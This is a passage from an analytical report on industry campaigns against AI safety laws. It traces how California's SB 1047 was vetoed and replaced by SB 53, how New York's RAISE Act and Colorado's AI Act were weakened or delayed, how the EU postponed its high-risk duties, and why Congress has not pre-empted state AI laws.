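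Wiener answered that the large developers had already promised to do this testing, so the bill would only require them to keep that promise. *Setting the Record Straight*, the bill campaign's reply to Congress, added that federal guidance on managing the risks had come out in July 2024. The bill's final text required developers only to consider such guidance. The August amendments weakened the objection about regulators but did not fully answer it, because a state agency would have written binding rules for the auditors.

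### Why did Newsom veto it?

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and applied "stringent standards" to even the basic functions of a large system. He said that regulation should rest on evidence about what AI systems can do. But he rejected the argument that California should leave regulation to the federal government, and said that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

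Newsom's complaint about small models is hard to take at face value. Opponents had spent months demanding that the bill exempt small developers, and supporters had agreed. SB 53, which he later signed, also uses the same compute threshold and puts most of its duties on an even narrower group of companies. His objection to stringent standards is more consistent with signing SB 53, which has far fewer of them.

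Wiener told KQED's *California Blinks* (2024) that the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill moved through the legislature. The same week he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom also vetoed a bill on self-driving trucks, but said he had offered amendments to that one. If Newsom had wanted a better version of SB 1047, he had time to ask for one. However, he may have avoided negotiating for tactical reasons, or may not yet have made up his mind.

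Lobbying could plausibly have influenced Newsom's decision. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against a recall vote. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organized local opposition. A former Wiener aide pointed to Newsom's presidential ambitions. Newsom said of the bill that it "depends on who the last person on the call was", which at least shows he was hearing from both sides and found the choice close.

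Timing does little to show whether the opposition campaign caused the veto, because Newsom already had a long record of protecting the technology industry. He vetoed a self-driving truck bill in 2023, and in August 2024 he signed a training partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). Politico called the SB 1047 veto one of his least surprising decisions of the year.

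Some evidence supports the lobbying explanation. Twelve days before the veto, Newsom said on stage that he worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers (Fortune, 2024). Meta had been making that argument since June, and Lofgren since early August. But the veto message doesn't mention open source, no public document shows that a lobbyist shaped the decision, and the people who attribute the veto to donor pressure were mostly outside the governor's office.

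Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that season. He also signed SB 976, which restricts addictive social media feeds for children, over the opposition of the technology trade groups Chamber of Progress and NetChoice. So industry opposition was not enough to get a veto. Members of Congress, well-known scientists and major donors also opposed SB 1047. The political scientist Thad Kousser told KQED that few people in Sacramento could judge the bill's technical effects, and that a governor who heard many industry voices call it dangerous might see a veto as the safer choice. This explanation doesn't depend on Newsom doing favors for donors. If Kousser is right, the campaign worked by creating doubt, partly through false claims.

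The campaign probably contributed to the veto. It is much less certain that Newsom would have signed the bill without it, given his record.

### The expert report and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he promised that a group of experts, with Li among its leaders, would advise on new rules. The bill's supporters were scornful. Li had opposed the bill, and her AI company, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action told Politico she doubted anything meaningful would result.

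She was too pessimistic. The group published its report in June 2025. The report took no position on any particular bill, but it recommended that developers disclose their safety practices, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect incident reports. It also favored outside evaluation. It found training compute useful as a threshold, preferably combined with other measures, which gave Newsom a principled reason to accept a threshold he had criticized the year before.

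Wiener had already introduced SB 53, which at first contained only whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The senate passed it 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Wiener didn't add safety duties until July, after the report, so the senate vote is little evidence of support for them. The July draft also required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

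| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Publish it, follow it, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish it and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden, but the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
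| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None, but developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury |
| Customer checks by computing clusters | Required | Not required |
| Main penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, whether or not harm occurs |
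| Whistleblower protection and CalCompute | Included | Included |

SB 53 also added provisions that SB 1047 lacked. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, which addressed the complaint about startups more directly than a training-cost threshold. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use in-house. SB 53's fines are much smaller, but the attorney general can seek one as soon as a company breaks its own safety plan. Under SB 1047, the large penalties would have been available only after harm occurred or when danger was imminent.

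The politics had changed along with the text. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and no major AI developer publicly opposed it, according to Politico's *Newsom suggests he will sign major California AI bill* (2025). OpenAI did not endorse the bill, and in August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed up to comparable federal or European ones. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again. Trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, still objected, which allowed their members to stay silent.

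### OpenAI's subpoenas

While SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits that had criticized the company. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Musk over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business. Nathan Calvin, who wrote the 2024 amendment summary, was by then Encode's general counsel. In October 2025 he wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home one evening in August. He said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, including messages about SB 53. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, reported a similarly broad demand.

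Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a court brief supporting Musk's side, so OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was coordinating with them. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin denied that Musk had any part in Encode's work.

The court brief gave OpenAI a legitimate reason to ask Encode about Musk, but it does not obviously explain a demand for messages about a state safety bill that had little to do with OpenAI's corporate structure. Answering such a demand is expensive for an organization with three full-time employees, whatever the sender intended. But nothing suggests that the subpoenas changed SB 53. Encode kept campaigning, and Calvin said he had stayed quiet about the subpoenas until Newsom signed the bill to avoid distracting from it.

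### Did the campaign win?

The opponents delayed mandatory safety plans by one year, but they hardly delayed California's power to collect large fines. California statutes normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, so SB 1047's first duties would have begun in January 2025. Its audits and main penalties would not have started until January 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

The narrowing matters more, because SB 53 dropped the release ban, the shutdown duty, the audits and the percentage fines, which were the parts that could have forced a company to do something it had not already chosen to do. The new bill was milder even though some supporters of SB 1047 had warned the industry after the veto that the next one would be harsher. Wiener wrote it knowing what Newsom had rejected.

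Andreessen Horowitz had wanted the law to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave developers alone, but SB 53 regulates developers. The law is closest to what Anthropic proposed in a July 2024 letter. Anthropic suggested that developers publish a safety plan whose content the state would not dictate, that the state punish dishonesty about the plan, and that a developer with a poor plan share liability after a catastrophe. SB 53 contains versions of the first two ideas and omits the third. Its 15-day reporting deadline, which Wiener had refused in 2024, also matches the letter. The match does not prove that legislators copied Anthropic's proposal, but it is more specific than any sign in SB 53 of the louder opponents' influence.

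How much the campaign contributed to the narrowing from SB 1047 to SB 53 depends on what Newsom would have done in 2024 without it. If he would have signed SB 1047, the campaign removed nearly all of the bill's strongest duties. If he would have vetoed it anyway, the campaign's clearest achievement was the August amendments, which were lost with the veto. He could have signed it, but his record makes it more likely that he was already inclined to veto the bill and that the campaign gave him more reasons and political cover to do so. The narrower approach spread beyond California when New York used SB 53 as a model for its own law.

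## How have laws in New York, Colorado and the European Union been weakened or delayed?

Opponents who fail to stop a bill can still try to weaken or delay it after it passes. In New York, Colorado and the European Union, legislators approved AI laws and later cut back or postponed them. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect.

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act passed the senate 58 to 1 and the assembly 119 to 22 in June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text of the bill, required large developers to publish a safety plan, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents. It also barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1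 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon.

New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill, and can make her signature conditional on later changes, known as "chapter amendments". Sponsors who refuse risk a veto. On December 9, Governor Kathy Hochul sent the sponsors of the RAISE Act, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, a draft that crossed out the entire bill. Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act...* reports that the replacement text was nearly identical to SB 53, California's milder law. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) gives the same account.

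The sponsors had ten days to negotiate and won back a few provisions. Hochul signed the act on December 19, and the agreed changes became law in March 2026 through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| Subject | As passed, June 2025 | Governor's draft, December 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
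| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training compute | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Same as the governor's draft |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, even if the incident is only suspected on reasonable grounds | Within 15 days, once an incident has definitely happened | Within 72 hours, even if the incident is only suspected on reasonable grounds |
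| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Not forbidden | Not forbidden |

The sponsors got the 72-hour deadline, but the amendment also narrowed the list of incidents that developers must report. The original bill required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Now they have to report a theft only if someone dies or is injured as a result, and by then the thief may have had the weights for months. The San Francisco Public Press argues that this turned an early warning system into a record of disasters. That is right about theft and loss of control, but developers must still report a dangerously deceptive model even if no one has been hurt.

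The revenue test exempts companies that have raised billions of dollars but sell very little. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* cites Safe Superintelligence, a startup that probably met the original spending test. Under the amended law, such a company still has to report incidents and publish basic facts about each frontier model, but the fines apply only to large developers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment also dropped the bill's coverage of "knowledge distillation", the use of a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The sponsors had included it partly to reach the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

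Some of the changes made the law stronger than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. Large developers must register with it, disclose their main owners and pay its running costs. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), the sponsors also got a requirement that safety plans explain "in detail" how a company handles each risk, instead of only how it approaches them, as in Hochul's draft. The office has opened registration, and the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

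### Did lobbying cause New York's rewrite?

After failing to stop the RAISE Act in the legislature, industry groups lobbied Governor Hochul, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025) describes. The trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress asked her to veto it, as did the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs. Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent over $100,000 on digital advertising against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Google showed the network's advertisements about the act more than six million times. The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities, ran a smaller campaign, spending roughly $17,000 to $25,000 on advertisements, according to Field's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (2025).

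Both sides also raised money for Hochul's re-election. Dayen reports in the American Prospect that the investor Ron Conway, who opposed the bill, and Tech:NYC, a local trade group, held fundraisers. Bores co-hosted one that brought in nearly $250,000. A poll showed 84% of New Yorkers in favor of the bill, and more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign it unchanged (The Tech Oversight Project, 2025).

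The best evidence for attributing the changes to organized opposition concerns Tech:NYC. Its representative told the New York Times that the group wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law, and Hochul's draft made that change. Tech:NYC (2025) praised the result as a step toward reducing the patchwork of state rules. Gounardes said he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. Hochul gave a policy reason in her signing memo, writing that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Her spokesperson said that campaign donations do not affect her decisions.

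One person who had seen the draft told Lapowsky, explicitly as a gut reaction, that the super PAC Leading the Future had probably "scared her". The group launched its first advertisement against Bores, who was running for Congress, in the same week. The advertisement probably came too close to the draft to have caused it, although reports that the group would target Bores had appeared in November.

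The timing suggests that Hochul took her wording from California's SB 53 rather than from New York lobbyists. The RAISE Act's text had been settled since June, and Newsom signed SB 53 in September, which gave Hochul a finished law that the largest developers already had to obey. According to Lapowsky's sources, her draft followed SB 53 so closely that it left out parts of the RAISE Act that Tech:NYC had told lawmakers it preferred. A New York lobbyist would probably have kept those parts. So some of the lobbying that weakened New York's law took place in California. For example, California's legislators narrowed the rule on stolen model weights shortly before they passed SB 53, and New York copied the narrower wording.

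The comparison test can be applied to the legislature and the governor, who faced many of the same groups over the same bill in the same year. Only the governor demanded major cuts. Lobbying may have worked better on one official than on 213 legislators, or Hochul may have liked the bill less. The campaign probably helped weaken the act, but its loudest members wanted a veto and did not get one. Because SB 53 was already law, Hochul might well have asked for something similar even under much lighter pressure.

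Gounardes told the San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and that the sponsors could not persuade it otherwise. The sponsors accepted the deal and promised to try again. Bores argued that New York had at least shown that SB 53 was a first step, rather than the limit that people in the industry wanted it to be. Illinois has since added the yearly audits that California dropped, which supports his view.

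### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, and had little to do with frontier AI. Developers of these systems and companies using them would have had to assess the systems' effects, run a risk-management program and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. People affected by a decision would have had the right to correct their data and appeal, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

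Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. In June 2024, he, the attorney general and the act's chief sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, published a letter promising to address concerns about the law and saying they were willing to delay it, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. The legislature failed to agree on changes in its regular 2025 session.

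Polis then called a special session in August 2025, mainly to repair the state budget, and added the AI Act to its agenda after technology companies and other businesses complained, according to Denver7. Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025) notes that he was also worried about the costs to state and local governments. Business Law Today's *Colorado’s AI Act* reports that there were four rival bills and more than 150 lobbyists. One bill would have repealed the act.

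After several days of talks, Rodriguez thought he had a deal. The Alamosa Citizen reports that it would have simplified disclosures, let people correct information about themselves, and changed how developers and users of AI shared liability. By Monday morning the deal was collapsing, and the Colorado Sun (2025) found that the main dispute was over how liable developers and users should each be when a system discriminates. Rodriguez said on the Senate floor that businesses, consumer groups, unions and educators had accepted the compromise, but the technology industry had rejected it overnight. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include large software companies, confirmed that it thought the deal "fell short". Rodriguez then amended the bill so that it only delayed the law's start date, from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

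Few episodes in AI legislation pass the timing and attribution tests so clearly. The objection came hours before the change, the sponsor publicly blamed the objection for the change, and a trade association admitted objecting. But Rodriguez's account does not explain why he needed the industry's consent. He may have lacked the votes, or expected Polis to veto a deal that the industry disliked.

The delay was a concession, because the 2024 act would have taken effect on schedule if legislators had done nothing. Rodriguez had promised to fix the law before it took effect, and he had wanted to do that work in the 2026 session anyway. A short delay also kept every duty in the law, while the repeal bill would have removed them. Representative Brianna Titone took her name off the delay bill and urged colleagues to vote it down, complaining that large technology companies did not want "any liability",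 according to The Colorado Sun (2025). The house passed the delay 48 to 14.

Business Law Today argued that the delay to Colorado's act was not a victory for the industry, since the act had not been repealed. That was true in August 2025, but the legislature later voted to replace the act. If it had taken effect in February 2026, companies would have been following it for three months by the time of that vote.

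President Trump's executive order of December 2025 singled out the Colorado act, and xAI sued over it in April 2026 with the Justice Department's backing. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, describes a temporary restraining order on April 27. The law firm Alston & Bird instead says that the attorney general agreed not to enforce the act until he had finished writing rules or the legislature had amended it. Neither account describes a final ruling that the act was unconstitutional.

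On May 14, Polis signed a replacement, with Rodriguez again among the sponsors. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) covers consequential decisions made with automated tools and takes effect on January 1, 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops the duty of reasonable care and the yearly impact assessments. Companies must still keep records and tell people about their use of AI, and can be fined up to $20,000 per violation.

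The cause of this second change is less clear. According to Bloomberg Government's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026), the new law omits a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged, so the lawsuit may explain that deletion. The broader cuts fit complaints that Polis and businesses had been making since 2024, well before the lawsuit or the executive order. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to the EU's agreement to delay its own law. That agreement came in May 2026, the same month as the new Colorado law, so it could not have started the rewrite, though the Commission had proposed the EU delay the previous November.

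The comparison test does not help much, because Colorado's act was the first of its kind and no other state has a close match. Even without the industry's campaign, Polis would probably have sought a weaker law. The campaign's clearest effect was to block the August compromise. This kept the act from taking effect before legislators could replace it in the 2026 session.

### The fight over general-purpose models in Europe

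The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no special rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to add duties for developers of all "foundation models". Companies had already been lobbying. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI argued that a system like GPT-3 was not in itself high-risk. Soon after the vote, executives from more than 150 companies, including Renault and Siemens, signed an open letter warning that the rules would harm European competitiveness.

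The most serious threat came from governments. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for the models themselves. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and both companies had lobbied against strict rules. One of Mistral's advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. This gave Mistral unusually good access, but it doesn't show that the company determined French policy, since a government hoping for a national AI champion would have had its own reasons to resist.

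The three governments did not get what they asked for. In December 2023, negotiators agreed on binding documentation duties for general-purpose models and stricter duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, for the most powerful ones. Limiting the stricter duties to a top tier was softer than the Parliament's approach, but the joint paper probably did not cause it, because negotiators were already discussing tiers in October. Open models below the top tier were also exempted from some documentation duties. This suited Mistral, which published its models' weights, but academic and open-source groups had wanted the same exemption.

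The final law keeps a small part of the three governments' proposal by letting developers use a code of practice to show that they comply. But the duties still bind developers that ignore the code, and the law provides for fines. Lobbying narrowed the rules for AI models and came fairly close to removing them.

### The Digital Omnibus

The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but it has postponed the duties on high-risk uses of AI through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. Parliament and ministers adopted them in June 2026, the trade federation Leaseurope reported. They took effect on July 27, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to begin.

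Stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement now have until December 2, 2027 to comply, according to The National Law Review. Systems inside products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, have until August 2, 2028. The Omnibus also tightened parts of the law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new prohibitions and wider enforcement powers for the Commission's AI Office. The prohibitions began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

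In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 large European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, wrote to the Commission asking for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause within days. Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, which was less than the companies had asked for. Judging by the timing, the campaign appears to have succeeded.

Unfinished technical standards are the other main explanation. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A standard makes that measurable by specifying, for example, which tests to run on a medical scanner and how to record the results. A company that follows the official standards can presume it meets the matching legal duties. Without them, it can still try to comply, but it has to guess what a regulator would accept. The Commission had asked Europe's standards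 bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the Omnibus as an attempt both to reduce the burden on business and to address these acknowledged implementation problems.

Comparing duties within the same law partly separates the two explanations. In their letter, the executives asked for a pause on both the high-risk duties and the rules for general-purpose models. The EU postponed only the high-risk duties, for which the standards were missing. The rules for general-purpose models started on time, and the Commission had published a finished code of practice for them in July 2025. This suggests that the companies' request was not enough by itself, and that the missing standards gave the Commission a reason for delay that it could accept.

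The Commission's proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, with an outer limit, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The adopted version sets fixed dates instead, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Fixed dates make planning easier and stop a slow standards committee from postponing the law again. But they also give companies the full 16-month delay, until December 2027, even if the standards whose lateness justified it are ready early that year. Company employees also help write the standards, so industry had some influence over both causes of the delay.

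Some delay was likely even without the executives' letter, because regulators could not easily enforce duties that nobody had defined. Lobbying may have affected the length of the delay and the decision to set that length in advance, but no public evidence shows how much.

### What opponents gain from more time

The table shows how long each law's main duties have been delayed. In New York and Colorado, the new dates apply to weaker duties than those first passed.

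| Duties | Original start | Current start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | March 19, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | About 9 months |
| Colorado's AI Act | February 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | 11 months |
| EU, stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| EU, high-risk systems inside products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

Delay most obviously saves companies money, because they do not have to pay for compliance until a law applies. It can also have permanent effects. The EU's AI Act generally exempts private companies' high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in early 2027 would have had to comply from its first day under the old timetable, but under the new one it may never have to comply if its design stays the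 same.

Delay also gives opponents another chance to change the text. During Colorado's five-month postponement, a new legislative session began, the president issued an order and a lawsuit was filed, all before the act could take effect. Supporters can use the time too, but they may lose their best advocate while they wait. Rodriguez was due to leave the Colorado senate in 2026 because of term limits, so after a longer delay someone else would have had to lead the next negotiation.

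Weakening a law usually helps opponents more than delaying it, because a postponed duty takes effect on the new date unless legislators act again, while restoring a deleted duty requires passing a new bill. When New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, the state will have an office to receive incident reports and a unit to enforce the rules. But the act will not forbid a developer from releasing a model, even after the developer reports that it poses an unreasonable risk.

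## Why has Congress not barred states from regulating AI?

Opponents of state AI laws have sought a federal pre-emption law since May 2025. They have not got one, despite a Republican president and Republican majorities in both chambers. The main obstacle has been the Senate, where Republicans held 53 of 100 seats. An ordinary bill usually needs 60 votes there to end debate, so Republicans needed at least seven votes from outside their party. A budget bill needs only a simple majority, but Republicans could lose no more than three of their own votes. The 2025 proposals offered Democrats almost nothing, and too many Republicans also disliked them.

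### The ten-year moratorium

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a moratorium on state AI regulation at a hearing in May 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him at the hearing that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be very difficult. According to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*, the investor Marc Andreessen and two founders of defense technology companies, Palmer Luckey and Joe Lonsdale, also pushed for the moratorium.

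House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into President Trump's tax and spending package, which the House passed by 215 votes to 214 on May 22. The moratorium covered most laws aimed at AI, including those on catastrophic risks, deepfakes and hiring software, and set no federal rules in their place. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the package, said in June that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. The vote is therefore weak evidence that a majority of members wanted the moratorium.

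In the Senate, the moratorium had to satisfy the Byrd Rule, which lets senators remove provisions from a budget bill if their effect on the budget is merely incidental. So Cruz made the ban a condition of receiving federal money. StateScoop reports that he first tied it to a $42 billion broadband program. After the parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, asked for a rewrite, he tied it to a new $500 million fund. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* reports that the parliamentarian found that the proposal complied with the rule.

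This change made the moratorium much weaker than its name suggests. An even split of the $500 million would have given each state $10 million, which California could easily have given up to keep its AI laws. Opponents argued that the new wording still put a state's share of the older broadband money at risk, which would have made keeping such laws far more expensive.

### Who opposed it, and why

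According to Inside Privacy, opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. Whatever they thought of AI, they had an institutional reason to object, because the moratorium would have taken away laws that attorneys general enforce and decisions that governors and legislators make. Arkansas's Republican governor, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, also saw it as a fight with the technology industry. She celebrated the Senate vote to remove it with the words "This is how you take on big tech!", according to The Markup's *State AI Regulations Safe After Senate Strips Moratorium From Big Beautiful Bill* (2025).

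Other opponents wanted to protect particular laws. Child-safety groups defended state rules on chatbots and sexual deepfakes, and unions defended limits on how employers use AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, worried about the Elvis Act, her state's ban on using AI to copy a musician's voice without consent. AI safety groups wanted California to remain free to enact SB 53 and New York to remain free to enact the RAISE Act. Populist Republicans such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri distrusted large technology companies and did not want to give them a decade without state rules.

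This coalition held together because the moratorium was broad. A ban on frontier safety laws alone would not have threatened Nashville's musicians, and few governors would have made a special effort to fight it.

### The days before the Senate vote

By the last weekend of June, Cruz's second version had failed to win enough support, and he began negotiating with Blackburn. They agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and on the use of people's names, images and voices. The deal would have kept the link to broadband money, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*.

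The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, so a company accused of breaking a child-safety law could have argued in court that the law was too burdensome to qualify. Advocates for children and artists objected to the deal as soon as they saw it.

Reports on Monday, June 30 described a compromise, but by the end of that day Blackburn had abandoned it and was leading an amendment to delete the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The other sponsors were Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. Blackburn said the provision could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should pass its own child-safety and privacy laws before blocking the states'.

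The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, during an overnight session of amendment votes, according to PBS News' *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Cruz withdrew the compromise and voted to remove his own proposal. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who also opposed the wider budget bill, voting against.

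The contest was much closer than the 99 to 1 vote suggests. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to delete the moratorium, they needed only four Republicans. Collins was sponsoring the amendment and Hawley had promised to fight the moratorium, so Blackburn may have been the third of those four. IAPP reports momentum behind the five-year version before she withdrew from the deal, and Cruz said Trump supported it. If the deal had held for one more day, some form of moratorium could well have become law.

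Once deletion was certain, a senator who privately favored the moratorium had little reason to defend it. Voting to keep it would have annoyed the senator's governor and given an opponent material for an advertisement, without changing the result. Cruz acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", according to *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*. Because the 99 votes were cast after the outcome was clear, they don't show how many senators would have accepted a compromise. Republican leaders were trying again within five months.

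The campaign against the moratorium passes the timing and attribution tests well. Blackburn switched within about a day of the objections, and both negotiators linked the collapse to people outside the Senate. Blackburn said the wording was unacceptable to those who most needed protection, and Cruz blamed "outside interests". His list of culprits included China, Governor Newsom and a teachers' union leader. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* points out that he omitted the Republican governors and attorneys general. Blackburn had opposed the original moratorium, so advocates only had to persuade her to return to that position.

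The House passed the moratorium a few days after the 40 attorneys general sent their objections in mid-May. House members had to accept or reject the whole package, while Senate rules allowed a separate vote on the moratorium. The comparison is only partial, but the states' opposition was evidently not enough until someone could force a separate vote.

### The 2025 defense bill

In November 2025, House majority leader Steve Scalise said Republican leaders were seeking support for adding pre-emption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defense policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so lawmakers often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump endorsed the plan the next day, warning that China would otherwise overtake the United States. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025)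 noted that the details were still secret and that neither the Senate majority leader nor the speaker of the House had campaigned for the plan.

Adding pre-emption to a defense bill was difficult because the bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called pre-emption a "poison pill", meaning an addition that could kill the whole bill. Many of the earlier opponents also objected again. Some Republicans suggested leaving states free to protect children and prevent fraud, but the party dropped pre-emption before the bill reached a final vote (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

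Lawmakers left almost no public record of the negotiations, so it is hard to say how much outside opponents contributed. The proposal needed Democratic votes regardless, but it offered Democrats no federal safeguards in return.

### The White House recommendation

Trump then issued an executive order, which also directed officials to draft a pre-emption law for Congress. In March 2026 they recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a minimally burdensome national standard. States could keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, and could still decide where data centers go and govern their own use of AI, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

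These exceptions addressed several of the complaints that had led to the moratorium's defeat. But the White House also said that states should not regulate AI development, calling it "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. That would rule out most of the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because those duties apply to the companies that build models. Parents' groups and governors would have had less reason to oppose this proposal, leaving AI safety groups with fewer allies. The recommendation had no legal force, and Congress has not enacted it.

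### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were the first to offer substantial federal safety rules in exchange for pre-emption. They released a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats on June 4, 2026. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use and deploy AI.

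In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits. They would also have had to hire licensed private organizations to continually assess whether their precautions were adequate. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models. CAISI had been receiving $15 million. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules alongside the Justice Department.

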